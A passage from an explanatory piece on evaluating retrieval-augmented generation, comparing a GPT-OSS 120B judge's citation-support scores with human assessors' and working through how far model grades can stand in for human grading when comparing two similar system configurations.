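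The organisers also had a model, GPT-OSS 120B, judge whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. It scored nearly every system higher than the assessors did. The gap varied widely between systems, as three of them show, so it does not cancel out when systems are compared.

| System | Human assessors | Model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 0.78 | 0.82 | +0.04 |
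| gpt41 | 0.57 | 0.63 | +0.06 |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 0.49 | 0.80 | +0.31 |

The assessors rated the second system 0.08 higher than the third, while the model rated it 0.17 lower. The organisers call the model a reliable substitute for human assessors in ranking whole systems, which is fair when the systems range from very good to very poor. But the team is comparing two similar configurations, and if the model's bias differed between them by 0.25, as it did between these two systems, it would obscure the gap the team wants to measure.

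### Ten claims are still ten claims

All these gains come from claims that people have not graded. If the model grades only the team's original ten claims, N equals n, the model's average cancels out of the formula, and the estimate is still the raters' 0.30 with a standard error of 0.19. Those grades contain no information about how B handles any other claim, and neither would grades from a hundred models on the same documents.

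The team therefore needs new claims, and collecting them takes time. Suppose it gathers 200 claims and the two raters grade a random 30 of them. With the model's help, the standard error is about 0.084 and the minimum detectable difference is about 0.24. Without the model, the raters would have to grade 52 claims to get the same precision. The model therefore saves the raters about five hours in total, but the team has to find 148 extra claims. If each one takes more than about two minutes to collect and check, the team saves no time overall.

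A larger team that tests new versions every week would gain more because it can reuse its claims, but it can't reuse the correction. The figure of −0.20 measures how the model's grades differ from the raters' on A's and B's documents. A new configuration C may fetch longer texts or more leaflets that the model favours more strongly. People would have to grade C's documents for the 30 claims before the team could trust the model's grades for the other 170.
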